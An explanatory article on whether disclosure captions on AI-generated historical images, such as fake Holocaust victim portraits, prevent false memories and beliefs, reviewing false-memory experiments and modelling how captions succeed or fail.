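# Can disclosure captions stop AI-generated historical images from implanting false memories?

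## What must a caption do to protect memory?

An AI-generated historical image is a synthetic picture that someone presents as a record of a past event, or that viewers easily take for one. Such pictures now circulate on social media alongside genuine archive photographs. The problem is older than AI. Psychologists have shown that a doctored photograph, meaning a real one altered to show something that was not there, can change what people believe about the past and sometimes what they remember of it. Platforms, lawmakers and archives now rely heavily on disclosure, which means captions, watermarks and file data that identify a picture as AI-made. A caption can inform people without protecting their memory, because a viewer may read it today and recall only the picture next month.

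### Invented photographs of real history

In May 2025 the Auschwitz-Birkenau Museum warned the public about a Facebook page called 90's History, which combined names, dates and biographical facts from the museum's posts about victims with AI-generated portraits. PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* (2025) shows one of these portraits beside the real photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch Jewish woman who died at Auschwitz. The museum condemned the practice as "a form of aestheticized distortion", according to The Jerusalem Post.

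Other pages invented the victims as well. One viral picture shows a curly-haired girl on a tricycle, identified by the poster as Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who died at Auschwitz. No such victim existed, according to CP24's *‘Incredibly offensive’: Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025). *Holocaust for Sale* (2025), an investigation by the fact-checking outlet Provereno, found nearly a dozen such pages. Many of the names belonged to real people in the database of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, but the pages made up their birthplaces and the circumstances of their deaths.

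A BBC investigation traced many of the AI-generated Holocaust images to creators in Pakistan who were exploiting a Meta programme that pays for views. Only a handful of genuine photographs from inside Auschwitz during the war exist, so there are few real pictures to compare with an invented one of a prisoner playing the violin. The Auschwitz museum's spokesman, Pawel Sawicki, told the BBC that commenters had also begun to dismiss the museum's own photographs as AI-generated. In January 2026 German memorials and archives published an open letter, *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site, 2026), asking platforms to label AI-generated content "without exception" and to remove whatever breaks the labelling rule.

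A fake colonial photograph from June 2026 shows that a disclosure added to one copy of a picture can be missing from others. The image appears to show a Bengali woman carrying a British merchant on her back in 1903. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Photo Labeled With Recycled Caption 'Bengali Woman Carrying A British Merchant'*, reports that OpenAI's verification tool detected a SynthID watermark, an invisible signal in the image that software can read. One Instagram user who had posted the picture rewrote the caption to apologise and say that it was AI-generated. A cropped copy on X had only a line expressing outrage at the colonisers, and a sharper copy on Facebook kept the 1903 date. The fake's caption was taken from a real photograph of about 1903 that has circulated online for years. A sceptical reader who searches for the caption will find that authentic picture and may well take it as confirmation.

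People also use AI to alter genuine photographs. In August 2026 an X user posted a colour photograph of English schoolchildren praying before their morning milk in 1944. The original, in the archives of the Imperial War Museums, is black and white. Thompson (2026), in *Real 1944 Photo Is AI-Enhanced, Colorized*, found altered faces and redesigned cups in the new version. A bare "AI-generated" caption on this doctored photograph would also mislead, since the children really did pray.

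### Captions, watermarks and metadata

A disclosure caption is visible text on or beside an image that identifies it as made or altered with AI or other software. A watermark is a mark in the image itself, either visible, like a company's logo in a corner, or machine-readable, like SynthID. Provenance metadata is information attached to the file about how it was made and edited, which viewers see only if software displays it. These categories can overlap. DW's *Why are "historical" AI videos so popular?* (2026) describes an AI-made YouTube video of the 1945 flag-raising on Iwo Jima in which the AI label sits inside the watermark at the bottom right. Hidden watermarks and metadata can affect what a viewer remembers only if platform software reads them and turns them into a caption.

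Viewers need captions to help them recognise AI-generated images. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites earlier tests in which people did only slightly better than guessing at telling AI-generated material from real material. Historical fakes can be even harder to detect. Marina Amaral, an artist who colours old photographs, pointed out in The Star's *Fake AI history photos cloud the past* (2024) that they often depict events from before photography or poorly documented moments. In those cases, viewers have no authentic picture to compare with the fake.

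### False memory and false belief

A false memory is a recollection of an event or detail that did not occur or was materially different. A false belief about the past is accepting that such a thing happened without feeling that one remembers it. A fake picture can produce one or the other, depending on the viewer's relation to the event.

People can form both false memories and false beliefs about their own lives. A Facebook post about Peter Kraus, a retired obstetrician in Queensland who escaped the Nazi death camps as a child, included a vintage-looking portrait of him aged eight. "The photograph is not of me," he told Summers (2026), in *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*. He wore glasses at that age, and the boy in the picture does not. Someone less sure of their past might come to remember sitting for the portrait, which would be a false memory, or might only infer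 that their parents had arranged it, which would be a false belief. People also make such pictures for themselves, and *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026) treats editing personal photographs with AI as a way of remembering.

Fake images of public events within living memory can also create both false memories and false beliefs. Most people experienced the 1986 Chernobyl disaster through the news, so they can mainly remember the coverage. DW examined an AI-made clip on X that purports to be surveillance footage of the explosion. A viewer who watched the news in 1986 might later falsely remember seeing this footage in the coverage. A viewer born in 2000 can only come to believe that such footage exists.

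"False belief" is the right term for a mistaken idea about history the viewer never witnessed. A 30-year-old has no memories of Auschwitz in 1943 to distort. Such a viewer can still misremember their own encounter with a picture. They may recall seeing the girl on the tricycle in a museum when they saw her on Facebook. This is a failure of source monitoring, the mental process of judging where a remembered image or idea came from. It counts as a false memory, but of the viewer's recent past rather than of the war. People who worry that AI will implant false memories of the Holocaust in the young are mostly worrying about false beliefs that feel well sourced.

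### How researchers measure the effect

The remember/know procedure, which the psychologist Endel Tulving introduced in 1985, comes closest to separating the two. Participants mark the events or details they recognise on a list. For each one, they answer "remember" if they can recall the experience itself, such as where they were and what they saw, and "know" if they are sure of the item but recall no such experience. If a picture raises only "know" answers, it has changed belief. The method depends on participants understanding a subtle instruction, and a vivid picture viewed ten minutes earlier may supply the detail that makes someone answer "remember".

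Confidence ratings are simpler. Participants rate how certain they are that an event happened, often on a numbered scale, before and after they see the picture, and researchers treat the change as the picture's effect. Very low initial ratings tend to rise the second time whether or not participants have seen a picture, so the design needs a control group. The ratings also measure belief more than recollection, unless researchers ask about the two separately.

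Numerical estimates suit public events. Participants see an original or doctored photograph of a demonstration and then estimate how many people took part. People form similar beliefs in everyday life. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* (2026) dealt with a crowd picture that was already online before the march it supposedly showed. Estimates are easy to compare between groups, though a few wild guesses can shift an average a lot. On their own, they are weak evidence about memory, because a participant who has never heard of the demonstration can base an estimate on the picture.

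Any of these measures yields a figure for how much a caption helps. Take three groups, with invented numbers. Those who see the original photograph put the crowd at 10,000 on average, those who see the doctored one at 18,000, and those who see the doctored one with a caption at 14,000. The doctored picture added 8,000 and the caption took away 4,000 of that, so the caption removed half the harm. In general:

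share of harm removed = (uncaptioned − captioned) ÷ (uncaptioned − control)

### From the label to the recollection

Safety researchers worked on a similar problem long before AI images. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a model in which a warning passes from a source through a channel to a person, who must attend to it, understand it, hold attitudes and beliefs that let them accept it, feel motivated and finally act. *A Communication-Human Information Processing (C-HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) explains that a failure at any stage can stop the process. A warning on a power saw only has to work until the worker puts on goggles, but a disclosure caption has to keep working after the viewer closes the app, so a model for memory needs a final step that covers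 this later period.

The caption has to reach the viewer. The apology on Instagram could not help people who saw only the cropped copy on X.

Viewers then have to notice the caption. Wogalter and colleagues recommend that warnings use large bold print, strong contrast, colour and borders, and appear close to the hazard in space and time. They cite an experiment in which 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the file cabinet they were handling. Small print in a corner watermark on a moving video is a much weaker design.

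A caption can help only if viewers notice it, understand it and believe it. Even for safety warnings, the required level of comprehension can be low. Wogalter and colleagues report that an international standard requires 67% of the public to understand a warning symbol, while an American one requires 85%. A symbol could therefore meet the international standard even if a third of people misread it. Wording also affects how people understand AI labels. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews earlier research in which participants correctly linked "AI Generated" with AI content but took "Manipulated" to imply an intention to mislead. How far people trusted a label in that research depended on its design.

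Next, viewers have to use the information when they judge what happened, and they may not do so even if they believe the label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages persuaded readers about equally whether they were attributed to an expert AI model, attributed to a human policy expert or left unlabelled. Those messages were written arguments, which readers could reasonably judge by their reasons, whoever wrote them. That hardly works for a photograph, because its value as evidence depends on a camera having been there.

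Finally, the caption has to remain linked to the picture when the viewer recalls the event weeks or years later. *Visual memory* (Woodman and Polyn, 2026) describes an experiment by Lionel Standing in which people looked at 10,000 pictures for a few seconds each and still recognised them with high accuracy days afterwards. It adds that memories of scenes and faces may fade more slowly than memories of words. If that holds for captioned images, viewers will tend to remember the scene longer than the caption disclosing that it was AI-generated.

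Treating each step as a probability gives a rough model of what a caption can achieve:

share of harm removed = P(reach) × P(notice) × P(believe) × P(use) × P(link)

Here P(believe) covers both understanding and belief. With all five steps at 90%, the caption removes about 59% of the harm; at 80%, it removes about 33%. The product can't exceed its smallest factor, so one weak step limits the caption's effect even if the other four work well. In *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, Possin (2026) collected 100 AI-made Facebook posts about concentration camps and found that Meta had labelled 34 of them. If that sample were typical and views were spread evenly over the posts, Meta's labels could remove at most about a third of the harm, however well people understood them.

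The model also helps interpret experiments. In a typical laboratory test, researchers place the caption beside the picture, so P(reach) is 1 and P(notice) is close to 1. If they question participants within minutes, P(link) has had little time to drop. A caption that removes half the harm under those conditions would remove about 17% if only 34% of the fakes carried it, before accounting for forgetting.

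The model makes strong assumptions, including that the steps are independent, which lets it multiply a figure for noticing from one study by a figure for belief from another. But a wary viewer is probably more likely both to notice a label and to act on it. If half of viewers notice the label and the same half act on it, the caption works for 50% of viewers, while multiplying the two figures gives 25%.

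The model also assumes that each step either succeeds or fails completely, although a viewer can half-believe a label or discount a picture a little. It assumes that all viewers are equally vulnerable, but the people who scroll past the label may be the ones the picture affects most. Finally, it assumes that a caption that passes every step removes all the harm, which is wrong if a picture still influences the judgement of people who know it is fake.

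The formula also leaves out the damage Sawicki described. Its product cannot fall below zero, so it cannot show the loss if labels on fakes lead viewers to distrust a genuine photograph from Auschwitz.

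## Do fake photographs change what people remember of the past?

A caption can remove only the harm that a picture does, so its value depends on how unlabeled fake pictures affect people. Psychologists began to measure this in the early 2000s, once home computers had made it easy to alter family snapshots. In some of their experiments, half the participants reported events that never happened. Researchers still disagree about how many of those people formed false memories, and how much of the effect comes from the picture rather than the accompanying story.

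### A balloon ride that never happened

Kimberley Wade and Maryanne Garry of Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand published the first of these experiments in 2002 with two colleagues in Canada. Twenty people each recruited a relative, a student aged 18 to 28 who had never been up in a hot-air balloon, and supplied childhood photographs of that relative. For each student, the researchers chose three photographs of real events, such as birthday parties, and used Photoshop to make a fourth that showed the child and at least one family member in the basket of a balloon.

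Wade interviewed each student three times over 7 to 16 days and asked for everything they remembered about each picture. When someone remembered nothing about the balloon, she told them that many people cannot recall childhood events at first. She then used a technique called guided imagery, asking them to close their eyes, picture themselves in the basket, and think about the weather, the people with them and the view over the side. The students also took the pictures home, with instructions to spend a few minutes each night trying to remember.

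Seven of the 20 students reported some memory of the ride by the end of the first interview, and ten did by the end of the third. Raters classed four of those ten memories as clear, because the students reported the ride itself and consistently added details that the picture did not show. The other six were partial, because the students described feelings or said who had been there but did not claim to remember going up. One student first said they had no memory of the ride at all, but at the third interview described a ride at school that cost about $10 and rose some 20 metres, probably on a Saturday, with their mother on the ground taking the photograph.

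On average, fewer than 30% of the statements in the students' accounts contained anything visible in the picture. The students drew the rest from the imagery exercises and from real events in their lives. Several said the ride must have happened because there was a photograph of it. They treated the picture as proof and then built the memory themselves. A caption can cast doubt on that proof, but it may come too late for someone who has already formed the memory.

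Researchers in Norway repeated the experiment with a ride on a Viking ship. Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025), in *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’*, report that four of the 20 participants had a false memory after the first interview and eight after the third. That is slightly below New Zealand's ten of 20, but six of the eight memories were clear, compared with four of the ten. The samples are so small that the New Zealand result is compatible with a true rate between about 27% and 73%, and pooling the two experiments (18 of 40) narrows the range only to about 29% to 62%. The repeated interviews, imagery exercises and homework also put far more pressure on memory than people meet on Facebook.

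### Doctored protests

Experiments on public events come closer to how people encounter historical fakes, because participants see the picture once and nobody coaches them. In *Changing History* (2007), Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus showed Italian participants either original or doctored photographs of two protests, the 1989 one in Beijing's Tiananmen Square and a 2003 demonstration in Rome against the war in Iraq. UC Irvine, where Loftus works, put the number of participants at 299 in its announcement, *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos*.

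The researchers took the famous Beijing picture of a lone man blocking a column of tanks and added crowds along the route. They added menacing protesters and police in riot gear to the picture of the peaceful Rome march. According to the online magazine Slate, people who saw the doctored Beijing picture were twice as likely to estimate that more than 500,000 people had taken part, and those who saw the doctored Rome picture were four times as likely to say that people had died. Those who saw the doctored Rome picture also recalled more physical confrontation, injuries and property damage, and were less inclined to join future protests. Both younger and older adults showed the effects.

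This design isolates the effect of the alteration well, since both groups saw a picture of the same event. The outcome is harder to interpret. A participant of 20 was a small child in 1989, so a high estimate from that person is probably a false belief rather than a false memory. The Rome results are better evidence about memory, because the march was recent and the Italian press had covered it. But someone who sees riot police may still infer injuries because such scenes usually end in them. "Twice as likely" could also mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%, so a caption might have to prevent a few false reports or many.

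### The Slate experiment

In May 2010 Slate ran a much larger experiment on its own readers. *The Memory Doctor* (Saletan, 2010) gave the first results, and *False memories of fabricated political events* (Frenda, Knowles and colleagues, 2013) later analysed the answers of 5,269 people. Each reader saw a photograph and a short description of each of four political events from the previous decade or so. Three events were real, and the software picked the fourth at random from a set of five invented ones. For each event, readers could answer that they remembered seeing it, remembered it happening but not seeing it, did not remember it, or remembered it differently.

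Half of them (2,650) said they remembered the invented event. More than half of that group, 27% of the whole sample, said they had seen it at the time. Rates varied a lot between the five invented events. The middle column below comes from Frenda and colleagues, and the right-hand column from Saletan's count of the first three days.

| Invented event | Remembered it | Remembered seeing it |
|---|---|---|
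| Hillary Clinton airs an advertisement linking Barack Obama to the preacher Jeremiah Wright (2008) | 68% | 36% |
| Vice President Dick Cheney rebukes John Edwards in a debate for mentioning Cheney's lesbian daughter (2004) | 65% | 42% |
| Obama shakes hands with Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad (2009) | 47% | 26% |
| Senator Joseph Lieberman votes to convict Bill Clinton at his impeachment trial (1999) | 40% | 15% |
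| George W. Bush entertains a baseball star at his ranch during Hurricane Katrina (2005) | 31% | 15% |

Some of these answers probably reflect real events that resembled the invented ones. Republicans did distribute an advertisement about Wright, and a few readers added comments such as "Don't remember the Lieberman part", which suggests that they recalled the impeachment but not the vote. The handshake is the clearest case of a false memory, because there is no record that Obama and Ahmadinejad ever met. The supposed meeting was barely a year old, yet one reader wrote, "The Chicago Trib had a big picture of this meeting".

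Slate then told readers that one of the four events was false and asked them to pick it out from the descriptions, without the photographs. Sixty-three per cent chose correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Among readers who had claimed to remember the fake, 53% chose correctly, while the published figures imply about 73% for everyone else. That left 1,256 people, or 24% of the sample, who remembered the invented event and could not identify it even after this warning. A disclosure caption gives more help because it identifies the fake picture, but the result shows how little a general alert can do for people who have already accepted an event.

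Slate's readers chose to take part, and they were not typical Americans. About 60% called themselves progressive and only 5% conservative, and half of the magazine's readership had at least a college degree. Frenda and colleagues found that readers who correctly remembered more of the real events were also more likely to remember the false one. They infer that politically aware people may be more susceptible, and they expect lower rates of false memory among people who know less about politics. A simpler explanation is that some readers answer "I remember" to most things, which would raise both scores.

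Political sympathy mattered for two of the five invented events. Liberals' odds of remembering Bush's outing during the hurricane were about three times those of conservatives, and conservatives' odds of remembering seeing Obama's handshake were nearly twice those of liberals. The comparison rests on few conservatives, though, as Saletan counted only 49 who saw the Bush picture. In a follow-up with 205 people, Frenda and colleagues found that events seemed more realistic and easier to imagine when they fitted participants' existing views of the politician's side. If the pattern holds more widely, people are most likely to remember a fake as real when it pleases them or confirms their views, and those people may also be the least inclined to accept a label on it.

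The Cheney item used an unaltered photograph of Cheney looking angrily at Edwards during the debate. Only the description was false, but the item still produced the second-highest rate.

### How much does the picture add to the words?

Every student in Wade's experiment saw the balloon picture and every reader in Slate's saw a photograph, so neither experiment can separate the effect of the image from the effect of the suggestion. Separating them would require a comparison group that gets the story without a picture.

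In *True Photographs and False Memories* (2004), Lindsay and colleagues described two real school events to each of 45 students, along with an invented prank in which the student had put Slime, a toy goo, into a teacher's desk. They also gave 23 of the students, chosen at random, their real class photograph from the time, which showed nothing of the prank. According to Brewin and Andrews's systematic review, *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (2016), 78% of the students with the photograph reported some recollection of the prank, compared with 46% of those without it. Excluding students who described images but did not take them for memories, the figures were 65% and 23%.

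A photograph can also have this effect within seconds. Strange, Garry and colleagues (2011), in *Photographs cause false memories for the news*, showed 98 students in New Zealand 40 news headlines for four seconds each and gave them eight seconds to answer "remember", "know" or neither. Two of the headlines were false, including one about an assassination attempt on Saddam Hussein in prison. Half the headlines came with real photographs loosely related to the story, such as the toppling of Hussein's statue in Baghdad. Students gave more "remember" answers to false headlines when they came with photographs, by a little over half of the typical spread between people's scores (*d* = 0.58). "Know" answers did not differ significantly.

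This is some of the best evidence that a picture can produce a feeling of recollection for a news event, since nobody coached the students and each could easily answer "neither", as they did for about half the false headlines. The evidence is limited, though, because there were two false headlines and the group that claimed to remember one without a photograph had only five students. Like the class photograph, these pictures were also real, so a disclosure caption would not have applied to them.

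Written accounts have produced false memories at least as often as fabricated photographs of the event itself. Garry and Wade gave 44 young adults either the doctored balloon photograph or a written account of the ride. According to Brewin and Andrews's review, 50% of the photograph group reported some recollection, compared with 82% of those who read the account. In a later experiment, Wade and three co-authors gave people both a picture and a description, in different orders. Those who read the description first reported more false images and memories than those who saw the picture first (67% versus 41%, according to the same review).

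Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2017) pooled 423 reports in *A mega-analysis of memory reports from eight peer-reviewed false memory implantation studies*. They applied one coding system and classified about 30% of the reports as false memories. The rate was 46.1% when the suggestion included personal details and an imagination exercise but no photo of the event, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Half of People Believe Fake Facts*. One possible reason for the higher rate without a photo is that a detailed picture leaves people less to imagine and later mistake for a memory.

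AI-made video has not changed this so far. In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) asked 436 people about six film remakes, two of which did not exist. Participants read a short description of each film and also watched a clip for three of them. The clips for the invented remakes were deepfakes, videos in which AI software had placed one actor's face over another's. One showed Will Smith as the hero of *The Matrix*. The table shows the share of participants who reported a memory of each invented remake.

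| Invented remake | Description and deepfake clip | Description only |
|---|---|---|
| *Captain Marvel*, with Charlize Theron | 75% | 70% |
| *Indiana Jones*, with Chris Pratt | 42% | 44% |
| *The Shining*, with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie | 40% | 39% |
| *The Matrix*, with Will Smith | 39% | 45% |

None of the four differences was statistically significant, and the simple averages were 49% with the clip and 49.5% without it. Some participants elaborated on their memories. For example, 41% of those who claimed to know the *Captain Marvel* remake remembered it as better than the original.

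The study defined a memory loosely, counting people who had not watched the film but said they had heard of it. People could easily believe they had heard of a remake with famous actors. The study also had no group that received no suggestion, so nobody knows how many people would claim to have heard of any plausible remake. Neither problem undermines the comparison between clip and text, because both affect the two conditions equally. Murphy and colleagues add that an earlier study of fabricated news stories also found no reliable advantage for deepfakes over plain text or text with a photograph. They limit their conclusion to films.

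The one contrary result is a 2010 experiment, described by Murphy and colleagues, in which people watched a doctored video of a fellow participant cheating at a gambling task. Those who watched it were three times as likely to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating as those who had only heard that such a video existed. A video may have more effect when the claim is an accusation that people want evidence for. But a signature is a poor measure of memory, because someone can sign because they trust the video, without remembering any cheating.

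### How many of these reports are memories?

Brewin and Andrews argue that researchers have overstated how easily they can implant memories. They consider belief, recollection, and how confident people are that an image in their mind is a true record. In their view, a full memory needs both recollection and confidence. They reviewed 22 sets of data on invented childhood events, most of which used no photographs. On average, 47% of participants reported some recollective experience, 25% did so once images that people did not take for memories were excluded, and 15% had full memories.

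The count in the balloon experiment also falls, from ten students to four, if only full false memories are included. Those four were on average only 67% confident that they had been in a balloon. The six with partial memories were 25% confident, which is hard to call remembering.

However, the drop from 47% to 15% is partly because each average covers a different subset of experiments, as research teams used different rating systems. The study with the highest rates, in which students came to report things like assaults and thefts in their teens, is included in the 47% and 25% averages but not in the 15%.

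*Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories* (Nash, Wade and colleagues, 2016) was a reply by five memory researchers, including Wade, Garry and Loftus. They cited the pooled analysis, then still unpublished, in which 22% of people had complete or substantial false memories and a further 9% had partial ones. They pointed out that some experiments in the review had used conditions meant to produce few false memories. They also argued that no laboratory rate can serve as an upper limit, because a graduate student who meets a volunteer a few times in a week or two exerts little pressure, and false memories become more common and more detailed with each interview. Even a rate of 15% would be alarming, they argued, since regulators would quickly withdraw a drug that harmed 15% of patients.

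The argument about pressure works well for psychotherapy, which both sides mainly had in mind. It applies poorly to social media, where a user might see a picture for three seconds. Seeing a fake many times in the same feed could create some of that pressure, but the experiments on fake photographs described here did not test this.

The dispute resumed when Murphy and another group of colleagues repeated a classic 1995 experiment by Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell, which used a written story about getting lost in a shopping mall as a child. Coders judged that 35% of the 123 participants had a false memory, mostly a partial one. Only 14% of participants said they remembered the event, though another 52% believed it had happened. Andrews and Brewin then reviewed the transcripts. In the Scientific American article *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*,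 they accept only five of the 43 coded cases as false memories, which is 4% of the sample. Half of the 43 people had described a real experience of being lost or something similar.

According to Drouin and colleagues, Murphy and a co-author replied that the critics had scored each account against six core details of the story, all weighted equally. One of these details was the child's age, which none of the people with full memories mentioned. Loftus, Wade and others objected that people mix fragments of real experience into both true and false memories, so a real fragment does not make the whole memory true. This is right in principle, but it does not justify counting every case as a false memory. A participant who says that they were often lost in shops but do not recall this occasion has not acquired one.

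The critics' distinction between memory and belief matters even more for public events. Brewin and Andrews cite a study in which two-thirds of participants seemed to say they remembered footage of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn, though no such footage exists. When the researchers questioned them in more detail, 80% of these statements turned out to express beliefs rather than memories. The fake Chernobyl clip could cause the same confusion.

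Nobody questioned Slate's readers in this way. If 80% of the 27% who said they saw the invented event also lacked a real sense of recollection, only about 5% of readers would have had one. That estimate is probably too low, because Slate offered a separate answer to people who remembered the event but not seeing it. The true figure is presumably between 5% and 27%.

Strict counting therefore reduces the number of false memories by half or more, but not the number of people who end up believing a false account of the past. In the shopping-mall experiment, belief without memory was almost four times as common as self-reported memory. When a picture shows an event from before the viewer's lifetime, most of the harm comes from false belief.

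### What a caption would have to undo

About half of the Slate readers accepted an invented event, so a caption that removed half of this harm would need to bring acceptance down to about 25%. A smaller group, 27%, claimed to remember seeing the event. If 5% of readers would say that about almost any plausible event, the picture and its description would account for the other 22 percentage points, and a caption that removed half of that effect would lower the rate to 16%.

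Effects of this size take large experiments to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 25%, researchers need about 55 people in each group. For a fall from 27% to 16%, they need more than 200. A small study that finds no benefit from a caption may therefore have missed one, which matters when interpreting the direct tests, including Robert Nash's experiments with disclaimers and an MIT study of labels on AI-edited images.

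These targets include both the picture and the words around it, but a bare "AI-generated" caption covers only the picture. In the film experiment, even if a label had made every participant disregard the deepfake clip, they would still have had the written description, which alone led about half of them to report a memory of the film. Similarly, a viewer who learns that AI made the picture of the girl on the tricycle may still believe that a girl named Hannelore Kaufmann died at Auschwitz, unless the caption also makes clear that she never existed.

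## Why do pictures sway memory even when they prove nothing?

Some photographs lead people to report false memories of events the photographs do not show. The class photograph did not show the Slime prank, and the photograph of the toppled statue in Baghdad did not show an attempt on Saddam Hussein's life. Pictures therefore do not sway people only by serving as proof, so a caption that exposes a fake may not remove all its influence.

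Psychologists have considered three explanations. People may trust a picture as evidence (credibility). They may later find the scene easy to bring to mind and mistake that ease for memory (familiarity). Or they may use the picture's details to imagine the event and later mistake what they imagined for a memory (imagery). A disclosure caption directly addresses only credibility.

### How people decide that they remember something

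All three explanations draw on the source monitoring framework, which the psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues set out in the early 1990s. It starts from the idea that people infer a memory's source from what the memory is like, because memories carry no label identifying where they came from. *Monitoring what is real* (2017) gives the example of someone who can hear a news story in their head but not see it, and so may conclude that it came from the radio and not from television.

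Johnson and Mitchell explain in *Source Monitoring* that memories of real events usually contain more sensory detail and a clearer sense of time and place than memories of imagined events. Imagined events leave more traces of the mental effort of making them up. These differences hold only on average, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. People therefore apply a rough standard and treat a mental image that meets it as a memory.

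People usually judge where a memory came from quickly and without noticing, but they check more slowly when a mistake would have serious consequences. Someone may vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, for instance, and then recall that Frank was out of town that day. Errors become more common when people divide their attention, concentrate on their own emotions, have little time or must tell apart similar sources. Scrolling past an upsetting picture on Facebook meets most of these conditions. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), which examines how well people remember what they created with and without AI, notes that confidence in judgements about sources is only weakly related to accuracy.

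### Proof, familiarity and detail

When people trust a picture, they need less evidence to accept a mental image as a memory. A student who trusts the doctored balloon photograph assumes that the ride happened, so a faint image of a wicker basket seems good enough to be a memory, though she would otherwise dismiss it as imagination. Adding riot police to the picture of the Rome march probably influenced people's memories partly in this way.

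People can picture a scene more easily once they have seen it, and they may attribute that ease to having lived through the event. Things other than pictures can create the same feeling. In one experiment, people rated how confident they were that certain things had happened to them as children, such as breaking a window while playing ball. They were more confident when they first had to solve an anagram of one of the words ("dwniwo" for "window"), apparently because they mistook the sudden ease they felt on solving it for a sign that the event was real.

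Pictures supply details that people can use to imagine an event. The class photograph gave students their old teacher's face, which they could place in an invented scene. *Source Memory for Mental Imagery* (2015) cites several studies in which vivid or easily formed mental images made people more likely to confuse what they had imagined with what they had seen. The name Hannelore Kaufmann alone brings very little to mind, but the AI-generated picture adds curls and a tricycle.

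An example with invented numbers shows how familiarity, detail and apparent proof combine. Suppose people score each mental image for its likeness to a memory and accept any that scores at least 7. Someone who hears about an event that never happened can imagine it only faintly, which scores 3. A picture adds 2 points for familiarity and 1 for detail, bringing the total to 6, which is still too low. But the picture also looks like proof, so the person lowers the standard to 5 and reports a memory.

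If the person believes the caption, the standard returns to 7 and they no longer report the memory, but the mental image still scores 6. If seeing the picture several more times adds a point of familiarity, the image passes even the stricter standard. The standard may also fall to 5 again if they forget the caption, as people often forget sources.

On this account, a caption should reduce belief a lot but leave a scene that comes to mind easily and in detail. It should protect less against vivid or repeated pictures. It can still help indirectly with familiarity, because a viewer who remembers the caption can attribute the feeling to the AI-generated picture.

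### Three versions of the same video

*Why do Doctored Images Distort Memory?* (Nash, Wade and Brewer, 2009) describes an experiment designed to separate the three explanations. Sixty students and staff at the University of Warwick each sat opposite a researcher and copied 26 simple actions on camera. After each participant left, the researcher filmed herself performing two more actions, such as saluting or clicking her fingers.

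Two days later, participants watched 12 short clips, ten of actions they had really performed and two of actions they had not. The researchers assigned them at random to three versions. In the first, a split screen appeared to show the participant watching the researcher perform the extra actions, which implied that the participant had then copied them. The second version was identical except that a mask hid the participant's half of the screen. The third showed a stranger performing the actions in a different room. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

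| Explanation | Clips that should distort memory most |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | All three versions about equally |
| Imagery | The two versions with the researcher in the original room |
| Credibility | The version that shows the participant |

After five minutes of anagrams, participants took a surprise test. They rated from 1 to 8 how strongly they believed they had performed each action and, separately, how well they remembered doing it. The test included two control actions that they had neither performed nor seen in the video.

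All three versions raised both ratings above those for the control actions, so seeing an action made people less sure that they had not done it. The version that showed the participant had the largest effect, more than 1.2 standard deviations (a measure of the spread in people's scores) above each of the others. The version that showed the researcher in the original room had no more effect than the one that showed the stranger. Nash and colleagues concluded that credibility was the main cause and that familiarity also contributed, but they found no detectable contribution from imagery.

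The result for imagery is the weakest of the three. With 20 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants also took the test only minutes after watching the video. The researchers suggest that detailed images might matter more after a long delay or when the supposed event happened longer ago. Both conditions apply to fake historical photographs.

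The clips of the stranger are the closest thing in this experiment to a captioned picture. Participants could not mistake them for a record of their own session, just as people who believe a caption should not mistake a fake for a record of history. The clips still distorted belief and memory. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody told participants to disregard the clips, but it suggests that a fake picture would have some effect even if everyone believed its caption.

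At the end, the researchers revealed that participants had not performed two of the actions in the video and asked them which two. Sixty per cent got both right, compared with fewer than 2% expected from guessing. So most participants could still work out the truth but had not used that knowledge when they gave their ratings. A caption might prompt the same slower check, but it would help less with history, since a viewer born in 2000 has no memory of 1943 to check against the picture.

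Seeing proof is more persuasive than being told it exists. Nash and Wade, in *Innocent but Proven Guilty* (2008), falsely accused people of cheating at a computerised gambling task. They told everyone that a video of the cheating existed, but showed a fake one to only half of them. Those who saw it were more likely to confess without resistance and to believe that they had cheated, and they tended to invent details more often. The video may only have been more convincing than the claim, or it may also have helped people imagine the act.

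The credibility of an AI-generated picture affects belief in a false headline at first, but largely stops mattering after a correction. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 Americans 20 false headlines with pictures made in the image generator Midjourney, mixed with 20 true headlines with real photographs. Participants believed a false headline more when they found its picture realistic and thought it strong evidence. After they read that the headlines were false, average belief fell from 4.14 to 2.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, and neither the perceived realism of the pictures nor their perceived strength as evidence still predicted belief.

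This fits the idea that a correction removes what credibility added. However, Guo and colleagues measured belief and memory for the corrections, not whether participants still had the scene in mind. They also left out the pictures when they corrected the headlines and when they tested belief afterwards. Correcting a fake with a caption on social media is harder, because viewers read the caption while looking at the image.

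### Photographs that are merely relevant

In the headline experiment with the statue, photographs also affected memory for true news. Strange and colleagues report that students said they remembered learning of 45% of the true events when the headlines had photographs, and 27% when they did not. The photographs did not depict the reported events. For example, a headline about Pope John Paul II's path to sainthood appeared with a picture of him praying. The pictures seem to have made headlines feel remembered whether or not they were true. Strange and colleagues tentatively suggest that some of the "memories" of true events were also false.

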